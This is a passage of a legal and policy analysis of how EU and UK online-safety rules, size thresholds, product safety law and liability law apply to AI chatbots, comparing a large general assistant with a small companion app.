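When OpenAI reported 120.4 million users, the Commission said that ChatGPT might fall within the Act but that it had to analyse such services case by case (Euronews, 2025). *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) noted that the Commission was still assessing the service when OpenAI's next figure, 159.1 million, appeared in late April.

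The dispute concerned Article 3(j), which defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and may return results "in any format". The last phrase helped the case for designation, since prose is also a format. On this basis, *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) argued that the Commission should look at what ChatGPT does for its users rather than whether it shows a list of links.

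It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argued that it acts as a host when it stores users' feedback to personalise results. But storing a user's feedback does not make the chatbot's answer something the user supplied. A simpler argument is that the recitals expressly list online search engines among intermediary services. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore qualify for the same reason as Google, but only for its searching.

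*Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at the think tank The Future Society, proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because it offers custom applications and persistent conversations. The Commission also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to PPC Land (2026), but classed it only as a search engine. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, sees a further function that resembles publishing, because ChatGPT produces its own content, but the Act has no class for this function.

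The Act's liability exemptions are open to search engines as well as platforms, and they do not cover information that the provider itself supplies. To qualify under either label, OpenAI would have had to show that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's information. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggested that the platform label would have given OpenAI a legal shield, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, but the Act's text makes this less likely. The recitals also keep the safety duties separate from liability.

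The more serious problem is that OpenAI counted only people who used ChatGPT's search features. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that these are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, since many conversations never involve a web search. The narrower count did not affect the outcome, because search users alone numbered more than three times the threshold, but it leaves open whether the new duties extend to the rest of the service.

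According to Politico reporting cited by The Next Web, the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that ChatGPT was "much more than a search engine" and named emotional dependency among the risks that the strongest duties do not cover. ChatGPT may search the web when a user asks for a crisis line's number, but it may not do so when a user spends an hour telling it that they are a burden to their family.

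Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a broader reading. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The recitals support this reading, since under them companies should consider all the algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk. If the same model writes both the search answers and the ordinary replies, a risk assessment that ignored the replies would leave out much of what determines its behaviour. But there is precedent for a narrower view. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. Neither side could settle the point in early September, when the full decision was still unpublished.

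The European Commission says OpenAI must comply by January 2027. From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, and assess them again before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on them. This could include a feature that makes the chatbot more like a companion. An independent auditor must check its compliance every year. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover.

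These duties require OpenAI to identify the risk and choose a reasonable response, which the auditor and the Commission can challenge, but they don't prescribe a crisis protocol. California requires a specific protocol for companion chatbots of every size but no outside audit. The EU method can adapt to dangers that legislators did not foresee, and researchers could use the data to examine how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But enforcement is slow. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and took two years to fine it €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

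### Services A and B under the Act

Service A, the general assistant, has 150 million monthly users in the EU. If it has a web search feature but no public posting, it reaches the top tier only when at least 45 million of those users, or 30 per cent, use search. With 60 million search users it would owe all the duties that ChatGPT now faces, but with 40 million it would owe only the general duties of a search engine, even though 150 million people would be talking to the same model in both cases. With neither search nor public posting, it could not reach the top tier.

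Service B, the companion app, has 12 staff and €3 million in yearly revenue, so it qualifies as a small enterprise as long as no larger company owns it. If it is an intermediary, it would have to provide a point of contact and clear terms. If storing conversations makes it a host, it must also handle notices of illegal content and report suspected threats to life. It would not have to give children the protections of Article 28, even if users could publish their own characters and the app met the definition of a platform.

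User growth alone would not end Service B's exemption for a long time. If it grew from 600,000 EU users to 30 million, with 40 staff and €9 million in revenue, it would still be exempt from Article 28. If it instead kept its 600,000 users but hired so many people, perhaps to review conversations about suicide, that it lost its small-firm status, the exemption would end 12 months later. Hiring safety staff could therefore bring new duties under the Digital Services Act, though the EU's AI Act and product rules apply separately.

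## The UK Online Safety Act: duties for all services, extra duties for large ones

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies its main duties to small services as well as large ones, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act exempts small firms from the duty to protect minors. But whether the UK Act covers a chatbot at all depends on what the chatbot can do. The Act can cover a tiny companion chatbot because its users can share characters with one another, but not a private one with millions of users.

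### Duties with no minimum size

The Act mainly covers search services and user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post or share. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), the government said more than 100,000 services were in scope.

All services covered by the Act must reduce the risk that people will use them for illegal activity, and must have systems for removing illegal content. These duties have been in force since March 2025, according to Woodhouse's (2026) House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act*. A service that children are likely to use must also protect them from some content that is legal, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Even an app with a few thousand teenage users can have this duty.

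Services that publish pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance, again whatever their size.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore £18 million for any company with qualifying worldwide revenue of £180 million or less, and this may be many times what a small company earns in a year. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other firms to withdraw their services from a company that breaks the Act or to block access to it.

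Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, lists chilling effects on small, low-risk forums among critics' objections to the Act. This is the fixed-cost problem that Bradford described. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum has to work out what the law requires, even if it requires very little.

### Where size changes the duties

Size matters in four other parts of the regime.

| Part of the regime | Measure | What it affects |
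|---|---|---|
| Categories 1, 2A and 2B | Monthly UK users, combined with a service's features | Extra duties for some of the most popular services |
| Ofcom's codes of practice | UK users, or the number of risks a service has | Which safety measures Ofcom recommends |
| Fees | Worldwide revenue | Which companies pay towards Ofcom's costs |
| Proportionality | The provider's size and capacity, considered together with risk | How much a provider must do to meet a core duty |

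Category 1 is for user-to-user services and carries the most duties. Category 2A is for search services, and Category 2B is for other user-to-user services. The criteria combine monthly active UK users with features such as a content recommender system, which selects what each user sees, or the ability to forward other people's posts (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). A service with a huge audience can therefore avoid Category 1 if it lacks the relevant features.

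The extra duties differ in kind from the core ones. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* describes them as greater transparency and accountability, more choice and control for users, and protection from fraudulent advertising. They have also taken much longer to implement. The threshold regulations came into force on 27 February 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), but Ofcom did not publish its register until 10 July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the first transparency reports are due by summer 2027, almost four years after the Act became law.

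Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that a provider can take to comply with its duties. Ofcom recommends some of these measures only for services that are large or have several risks. A small service with several risks can therefore face some of the same recommendations as a large one, which would not happen under a threshold based only on user numbers. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains draft amendments to the codes, submitted to the government on 16 November 2026.

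Only providers whose revenue reaches a set threshold have to pay fees. The law uses revenue here to judge ability to pay, which is the purpose it suits best. A small provider that pays no fee still has all the core safety duties.

The Act requires proportionate measures, and what is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity and partly on the risks it has found in its own assessment. A small forum might reasonably rely on one moderator where a social network would need thousands of staff and automated detection. But a small forum with a serious suicide risk could not use its size as a reason to do nothing. However, a firm of 12 people may find it harder to judge what is proportionate than to check whether it has passed a numerical threshold.

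### The dispute over "small but risky" services

A website where people exchange suicide methods can be extremely dangerous with only a few thousand users. An amendment to the Online Safety Bill let ministers place services in Category 1, which carries the strictest duties, because of their functions alone, however few users they had. Ministers still kept user numbers as a criterion in the regulations, and suicide-prevention groups objected that dangerous small sites would escape those duties. UK Parliament's timeline of the regulations (2025) lists a motion objecting to them that could not block them.

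Ministers set the thresholds after research and advice from Ofcom. The Act required them to consider how a service's users and functions affect how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. The size of the audience affects that spread. A test based on functions alone could also cover many harmless services, because recommender systems and sharing buttons are common.

The core duties still apply to small sites, and Ofcom has enforced them. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) lists suicide forums among the main targets of Ofcom's enforcement so far, along with pornography sites that have weak age checks and defiant sites such as 4chan. Small services outside Category 1 may therefore still face enforcement.

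Category 1 duties may also add little on the most dangerous sites. Giving users more control over what they see may help someone avoid posts about suicide on a general social network, but it would do little on a forum that exists to discuss suicide methods. The objection to a size threshold is stronger for a small service with mixed content, where an adult might want those controls but has no right to them because too few people use the service.

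The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, complained that the law selects services by audience size and features rather than by risk to the public, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. The foundation feared that Wikipedia would have to meet duties designed for large social networks. The High Court dismissed its challenge to the thresholds, but Mondaq's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's challenge to Online Safety Act thresholds* notes that the judgment left open the possibility of future challenges.

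The case still led Ofcom to rethink its approach to proportionality, Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan*. According to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, it also delayed the register, which the industry had expected in summer 2025. In July 2026, Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently a Category 1 service, based on what the foundation called a "novel reading of the law". PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026) reports that Wikipedia remains on a list of services that Ofcom could later move into the category.

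Suicide-prevention groups and Wikimedia wanted different outcomes, but both objected that the number of users is a poor measure of danger. The argument over which services were large enough also delayed duties for all the categorised services by about a year, which is the kind of problem Goldman and Miers warned about. The core duties were not delayed because they didn't depend on that decision.

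### Which chatbots the Act covers

According to Ofcom, a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact with it but not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that fails any of these conditions is at least partly covered.

| How the chatbot works | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private conversation only, with no search and no pornography | Outside the Act |
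| Searches several websites to answer a question | Covered as a search service |
| Lets users share content or publish characters for other users | Covered as a user-to-user service |
| Can generate pornography | Must use highly effective age assurance |

This test does not depend on the number of users. An operator with 20 million UK users could be outside the Act, and one with 2,000 could be inside it because it added web search. The features in the test are also weak evidence of how dangerous a private conversation is, since the lack of a search function doesn't make a companion app safer for someone who talks to it about suicide every night.

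The government accepts this criticism. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, acknowledges that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. In its example, Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images but could not investigate the standalone Grok chatbot in the same way.

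Covering a chatbot under the Act may not help much either, because the duties could apply to only some of its output. Rei-Anderson points out that, for the illegal content duties, user-generated content must be content that other users may encounter. A chatbot's private reply to one person probably doesn't meet that test. For search services, the duties concern content that a user may encounter in search results, which the Act defines as results in response to a search request "made by the user". If the chatbot runs a search that the user didn't request, the material it finds might not qualify.

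In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom took the broader view that when users can create chatbots and make them available to others, anything those chatbots generate is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson considers this questionable where the output stays in a private conversation. That narrower reading fits the Act's wording better, although Ofcom's would protect more people. The disagreement matters most for companion apps with user-made characters, because a character can be public while every conversation with it is private.

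The duties also fit chatbots badly. When a user-to-user service assesses its risks, it must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. This makes sense for a video that thousands of people forward, but a harmful chatbot conversation can endanger one person without spreading.

### What the two Acts of 2026 changed

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 both became law on 29 April 2026. They gave ministers powers to impose the Online Safety Act's core duties on standalone chatbots by regulation, but neither Act imposed those duties immediately.

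Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. Ministers can give these services duties similar to those of social networks and search engines, and can rewrite the Online Safety Act's definitions to fit. They could therefore avoid the problems Rei-Anderson identified, but only if they write new duties for private conversations instead of copying the existing ones.

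The regulations could also require operators to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This form of incident reporting would cover only one kind of crime, so an operator would not have to report that its chatbot had responded badly to a suicidal user.

In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Yan (2026) quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, calling the result a "partial solution". Because the Crime and Policing Bill was about crime, its chatbot power had to concern illegal activity, but many of the problems with chatbots involve mental health and addiction. The government counts content that encourages suicide or self-harm among the illegal material it wants to address. But an app that makes a lonely user dependent on it, or fails to notice their distress, may produce nothing illegal. The power is therefore a poor basis for a full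 crisis protocol, which has to respond to what the user says as well as restrict what the chatbot says.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act can cover some legal but harmful uses. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that ministers can require specified services to keep out children below a certain age or to restrict features, for example with time limits and curfews. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) notes that ministers must use these powers as they consider appropriate after a consultation, which included age limits and time limits for chatbots. Enforcing an age limit would normally require age assurance, so an operator could have to use it even if the rest of the Online Safety Act did not apply to its service.

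The restrictions on chatbots were still to come in December 2026. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) describes plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks for users under 18. A separate social media ban for under-16s would apply to platforms based on what they do. Smith quotes a minister as saying it would cover user-to-user platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm.

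#### Whether supplying an unsafe chatbot became a crime

Law firms have given conflicting accounts of whether the Crime and Policing Act also created a criminal offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot. The House of Lords approved such an offence on 18 March 2026, punishable by up to five years in prison. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the offence would have covered developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, this meant content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to security. For children, it also included pornography and content encouraging suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

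The Lords' offence appears not to have survived in the final law, as the government preferred regulation by Ofcom to criminalisation. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence of this kind as part of the Act, while RPC was still calling it a proposal on 11 June, six weeks after the bill became law. Section 248, the enacted provision on AI services, supports neither account, because it gives ministers a power to make regulations and creates no offence. Osborne Clarke lists new offences for tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, but none for chatbots in general. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties as crime bill becomes law* (2026) likewise describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal content rules.

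The image-generator offences apply to individuals as well as companies, so a person who supplies a tool for making fake intimate images can be liable however small the service is.

#### A duty that depends on popularity with children

The Crime and Policing Act will also require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies, unless they decide not to investigate or are satisfied that information about the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom can then order services to preserve the child's data. This matters for chatbots because the conversations may be the only record of what happened.

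The coroner may not know which services the child used, so the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) proposes sending automatic notices to the kinds of service that research shows are most popular with children. This is sensible when nobody knows where to look, but it works least well for a small companion app that a child used in secret. The list of recipients can include only services regulated under the Online Safety Act, so a private chatbot outside the Act could not be on it, even if millions of children used it.

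### Whether the new chatbot rules will have a size limit

In February 2026 the UK government promised to make "all AI chatbot providers" follow the illegal content duties. But the memorandum of 2 March said regulations could exempt certain types of service, or services below a set threshold, to keep the rules targeted and proportionate. The final Act lets ministers exempt specified kinds of AI service from particular duties and give themselves a power to set threshold conditions like those for Categories 1, 2A and 2B.

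The government opened a consultation on using these powers on 8 December 2026. Reuters (2026), in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots*, reported that the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and that ministers want views on how to close the gap, not whether to. The consultation asks which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do. It also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International mentions "targeted exemptions", but the government's announcement gives no minimum number of users.

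The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Because it did not expect to do so in 2026, it also had to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December. Members of Parliament will be able to approve or reject the regulations but not amend them. If ministers include a size exemption that some members consider too generous, those members will have to accept it or lose the new protections altogether.

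Setting a minimum size for all the duties would depart from the rest of the Online Safety Act. Small forums and search services already have to address illegal content, and it would be odd to exempt a small chatbot that carries the same risk. DCMS also notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. Harm is even harder to see on an obscure app than on a famous one. Exempting particular kinds of deployment is easier to justify. A chatbot that only tells customers when their parcels will arrive poses little risk of encouraging suicide, even if a very large company runs it.

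Ministers could instead follow the Act's existing structure, applying the core duties to every chatbot that poses a real risk and requiring transparency reports only from the largest. The Act already requires ministers to include a risk test for services based abroad. A foreign AI service would be covered only if it had links with the UK, which, according to the memorandum, would mean that people in the UK could use it and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it posed a material risk of significant harm to them.

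### Services A and B under the UK rules

If Service A, the large general assistant, can search the web, it is a search service and has the core duties in the UK. Unlike under the Digital Services Act, these duties apply regardless of how many people use the search feature. The number of UK users would matter only for extra duties, such as those in Category 2A. If Service A had no search, no sharing between users and no pornography, it would currently be outside the Online Safety Act, despite its revenue of billions of euros. Even with search, its operator could argue that the duties do not cover answers written entirely by the model.

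Service B, the companion app, has 200,000 monthly users in the UK, or about one person in 350. If it offers only private conversations with its own characters and meets Ofcom's other two conditions, it has no duties under the Act. If it lets users publish characters for others, it becomes a user-to-user service and must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use it, it must also protect them. The Digital Services Act would exempt it from the corresponding duty.

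Service B is too small to be listed among the widely used services in Ofcom's register, and Ofcom would consider its size when judging which safeguards were proportionate. But the maximum fine of £18 million is more than six times its yearly revenue. This gives the firm a strong reason to comply, but also a reason to remove published characters and return to private conversations. Its users may face the same risks there, and the Act will not apply to those conversations until ministers make the new regulations.

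## Size exemptions in product safety and liability law

UK ministers deciding whether to exempt small chatbots can draw on long experience with physical goods. Toys, food and cosmetics are made by one-person workshops as well as multinationals, and legislators have often excused the smallest makers from proving that their products are safe. Exemptions from the duty to make safe products are less common, although food and cosmetics law both contain some. The risk of being sued also puts pressure on firms of every size, though a small firm may not have the money to compensate an injured person.

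### Testing relief for small toy makers

A US maker or importer of children's products must normally pay an approved laboratory to test them, and then certify that they meet the safety rules. CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing*, a guide from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (the federal regulator of household goods), explains how the smallest firms can avoid some of that testing. A firm must meet two conditions:

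- Its revenue from all consumer products in the previous calendar year was no more than $1,480,296, the current limit in CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*. The limit that CPSC applied in 2012 was $1 million.
- It made no more than 7,500 units of the product in that year.

As in the Digital Services Act's test for small firms, the revenue figure includes companies under common control. Exceeding either limit ends the relief.

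The unit limit closely follows the fixed-cost argument. If a laboratory charged a hypothetical $1,500 to test a wooden train, the test would add $5 to the cost of each train in a batch of 300, but only 20 cents in a batch of 7,500.

The relief covers only some hazards. CPSC's Group A requirements, which include those for lead paint and small parts that could choke a child, always call for testing by an approved laboratory. For Group B, which includes phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), a small maker may test the toy itself, use another laboratory or rely on a supplier's written assurance. If it can do none of these, it must pay for an approved laboratory. The safety limits, the certificate and the tracking label are required of everyone.

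CPSC explains that an importer gets the relief only if the foreign manufacturer is also small. A shop that imports 200 dolls from a factory that makes a million must have its dolls tested. By the same reasoning, many small chatbot operators would get no relief. A companion app with a dozen staff may rent its model from one of the largest AI companies, which can spread the cost of testing over all its customers.

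CPSC can also withdraw the relief for a Group B requirement if it decides that outside testing is reasonably necessary to protect health and safety. Firms must register every year, and retailers can use the public list to check a maker's claim to be exempt. App stores could use a similar list for chatbots.

The toy rules work partly because they set numerical limits. A toy that exceeds the lead limit is illegal whether or not anyone has tested it, but no comparable number defines an adequate chatbot response to a suicidal user. If a law requires a distress detector but exempts small operators from testing it, they may install one that misses most cases without anyone finding out. A supplier's assurance is also less reliable for a chatbot than for paint, because the operator's character instructions can change how the model behaves.

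### Reports of defects and injuries

Product laws give small firms much less relief from the duty to report dangers. Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers and retailers of every size to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about defects that could create a substantial hazard. According to PolicyRisk, companies have 24 hours to report, and the maximum civil penalty for related violations is $17.15 million. PolicyRisk also puts CPSC's staff at about 500, which helps explain why the agency relies on companies to report.

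Section 37 of the same Act requires a manufacturer to report when at least three lawsuits over one model of a product, each alleging death or grievous bodily injury, end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The section has no size threshold, but a popular product will reach three cases sooner than an obscure one.

Suppose one user in a million succeeds in such a case in each two-year period. A chatbot with 100 million users would produce about 100 cases, while Service B, the companion app with 2 million, would produce two and have nothing to report under section 37. If Service B were ten times as dangerous per user, it would produce about 20 cases and easily reach the trigger. The number of cases therefore reflects risk as well as size, unlike a user threshold.

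Section 37 leads to reports slowly, though, because pending cases don't count. By May 2026 a California court was handling twelve cases against OpenAI together, according to the National Law Review. Under a rule like section 37, OpenAI wouldn't have to report those cases until three of them had ended in settlements or judgments. Section 15(b) is a better model for chatbot incidents because it requires a report as soon as the firm has the relevant information.

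Neither section is likely to cover a chatbot app, because the Act defines a consumer product as an "article", a word that fits a talking toy better than software on a phone.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, binds sellers of every size. When a manufacturer learns that its product has caused a death or serious injury, it must notify, without undue delay, the authorities in the country where the accident happened. The regulation's recitals mention the mental health risks of connected products, especially for children. But the regulation covers "items", so it is less certain whether it applies to an app without a device.

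The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected devices and software, gives small firms some relief on reporting. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as Slaughter and May noted. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Micro and small firms have the same duties, but regulators cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

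This kind of relief would suit incident reports about chatbots. A firm with 12 staff may have nobody working on a Sunday to write a report, but it could write one by Wednesday. The Cyber Resilience Act itself would rarely require such a report, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm without a security breach.

### Food and cosmetics

US food and cosmetics laws go further than the toy rules by exempting small producers from some of the work of making a product safe.

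| US rules | Size limit | What a small firm can skip | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | $1,480,296 in revenue and 7,500 units | Some outside testing | Safety limits, certificate, labels |
| Cosmetics | Average yearly cosmetics sales under $1 million | Good manufacturing practice, registration | Evidence of safety, reports of serious reactions |
| Food facilities | Average yearly food sales under $1 million | A full hazard analysis and prevention plan | A statement to the regulator, the ban on unsafe food |
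| Fruit and vegetable farms | Average yearly produce sales of $25,000 or less | Federal growing and handling standards | The ban on unsafe food |

The limits for cosmetics, food and farms rise with inflation. The farm exemption is the clearest counterexample, because it frees small farms from standards on matters such as clean water and workers' hygiene, which directly affect whether people fall ill. A farm below the limit still isn't allowed to sell contaminated lettuce, but federal rules don't specify how it must prevent contamination.

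The cosmetics exemption depends on the hazard as well as the size of the firm. A firm loses it by making cosmetics that regularly touch the membranes of the eye, that people inject or use internally, or that change a person's appearance for more than 24 hours and that users aren't expected to remove. Legislators could limit a chatbot exemption in the same way, so that a small shop's order-tracking bot might qualify but a companion chatbot that holds long, intimate conversations would not.

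A crisis protocol combines several kinds of duty. The referral notice and the distress detector are safety features of the product itself, like a secure battery cover on a toy. An independent audit is a way to prove compliance, and a written risk assessment most resembles the hazard plan that small food facilities can skip. Product law therefore offers good precedent for excusing small operators from audits and some for simplifying their risk assessments, but little for exempting a small companion app from the notice or the detector.

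### Whether a chatbot is a product

Safety regulation mostly applies before anyone is hurt, while liability law lets an injured person sue afterwards. Under strict product liability in the US, a company can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, but the doctrine generally doesn't cover services. One test for a defect is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, and it has no minimum number of customers. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a case over a teenager's suicide, argue that ChatGPT was defective under this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

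The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked extensively with characters on Character.AI. The company asked the judge to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing that its app was a service.

The judge held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app's design rather than from the ideas it expressed. US courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example in cases about violent video games. But a Florida trial court had found that Lyft's driver app was a product in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's distracting design. Garcia likewise complained about design choices, saying that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude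 indecent content, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms.

The judge also allowed the negligence claim to continue, reasoning that the defendants had released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control. A 12-person firm that writes its own characters has as much control over such risks as a large company does.

*Garcia* carries less weight as precedent than its fame suggests. The judge assumed the allegations were true because the decision was about whether the case could proceed. The court refused to send the question to an appeals court early. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends companies, notes that the parties settled before any decision on the merits. The distinction between design and ideas is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a sentence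 encouraging suicide is both an expression and a result of how a company trained its model.

AI companies still dispute that product liability law covers chatbots. In the coordinated California cases, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", which the National Law Review considers decisive if a court accepts it. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google has argued that a chatbot's outputs are too dynamic for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI* go ahead, but the ruling was about whether to wait for a related state case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role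 won't be halted*, 2026).

Plaintiffs could still sue on other grounds if courts decide that chatbots are services rather than products. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing features that harmed young users, even though lawyers still debate whether social media platforms are products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, their main charge was that it had made unfounded safety claims. A small companion app that advertises itself as safe for teenagers could face the same charge.

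#### The EU's answer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Under its recitals, software includes AI systems and is covered whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The recitals also say that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. But a chatbot composes each answer in response to the user, whereas an e-book's text is fixed in advance, so a dangerous answer looks more like faulty software. National courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's answer counts as information.

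The directive covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which matters particularly for companion chatbots. A user who develops diagnosed depression could claim compensation, but one who was only upset could not. US law can be narrower, and Arnold & Porter describe a court ruling that product liability claims under New York law require physical injury.

The old EU rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, a threshold based on the harm rather than the size of the firm. The new directive abolishes that threshold and also covers the loss of personal data, so someone who pays €300 to restore files that a chatbot deleted could now claim the cost. None of these rules exempts a small manufacturer from liability to people it injures.

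### When the firm cannot pay

Firms below every regulatory threshold can still be liable, but victims receive compensation only if someone can pay. If the company cannot, suing its owners is difficult. Florida courts, for example, make shareholders pay a company's debts only if the shareholders used the company for an improper purpose.

A firm with few assets also has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose an operator without a distress detector has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a death for which a court would award $10 million. A detector would remove that risk for $50,000 a year. It is worth buying because it would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm a year. But an operator with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it saves $30,000 a year by going without the detector.

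Kaplow described this problem. The calculation supports a law requiring small firms in particular to buy a detector, since the threat of a lawsuit alone may persuade a large firm to buy one.

Insurance could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to ask about safeguards. But cover may be getting harder to find. The newsletter article *the warning label*, by scenarica, reports that ISO, which drafts standard insurance wording in the US, issued clauses in January 2026 that exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI. The article treats these clauses as evidence that insurers see chatbots as products, but that inference is weak because insurers exclude many risks that they find hard to price.

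Victims may do better by suing a larger company further up the supply chain. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had built the original model, supplied the computing power and known of the dangers. The judge let the claims against Google proceed because it could be liable as a component maker if it had substantially helped to integrate its technology into the app, and could also be liable for knowingly assisting the distribution of a defective product. Publishing similar technology would not by itself have made Google a component supplier. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of apps on standard terms could therefore argue that it played no part in building any of them. Under Florida law, it could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

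The EU directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The only relief it gives small software firms is that a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim the compensation from them. This is better than exempting small firms from liability, because it doesn't reduce what the victim can claim. If every liable firm is insolvent, EU countries may compensate victims from a public scheme, but the directive doesn't require one.

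### Services A and B under product law

Service B is too large for the toy makers' testing relief, even though the Digital Services Act treats it as a small enterprise. Its €3 million in revenue is more than twice the limit, and its 2 million users are 267 times the limit of 7,500 units. The comparison shows how narrow Congress made the relief for toys, although users and units are not equivalent, because another copy of an app costs almost nothing to make.

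In the EU, Service B would have the same liability for a defective chatbot as Service A, the large general assistant, but a €10 million award would be a minor expense for Service A and more than three years' revenue for Service B. Non-fatal injuries could also threaten Service B. According to *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), California's companion chatbot law lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. Service B has 500,000 users in the US, and between 3,000 and 4,000 awards of $1,000 would use up a year of its revenue.

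Service B's users would be better protected if Service B rented its model from Service A's owner, because an injured user in the EU could then claim against that owner for a defect in the model. The claim would probably fail if the danger came only from a character that Service B had written. The user could then claim only against Service B's 12-person firm.

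## US chatbot laws: safety duties for every operator, audits by revenue

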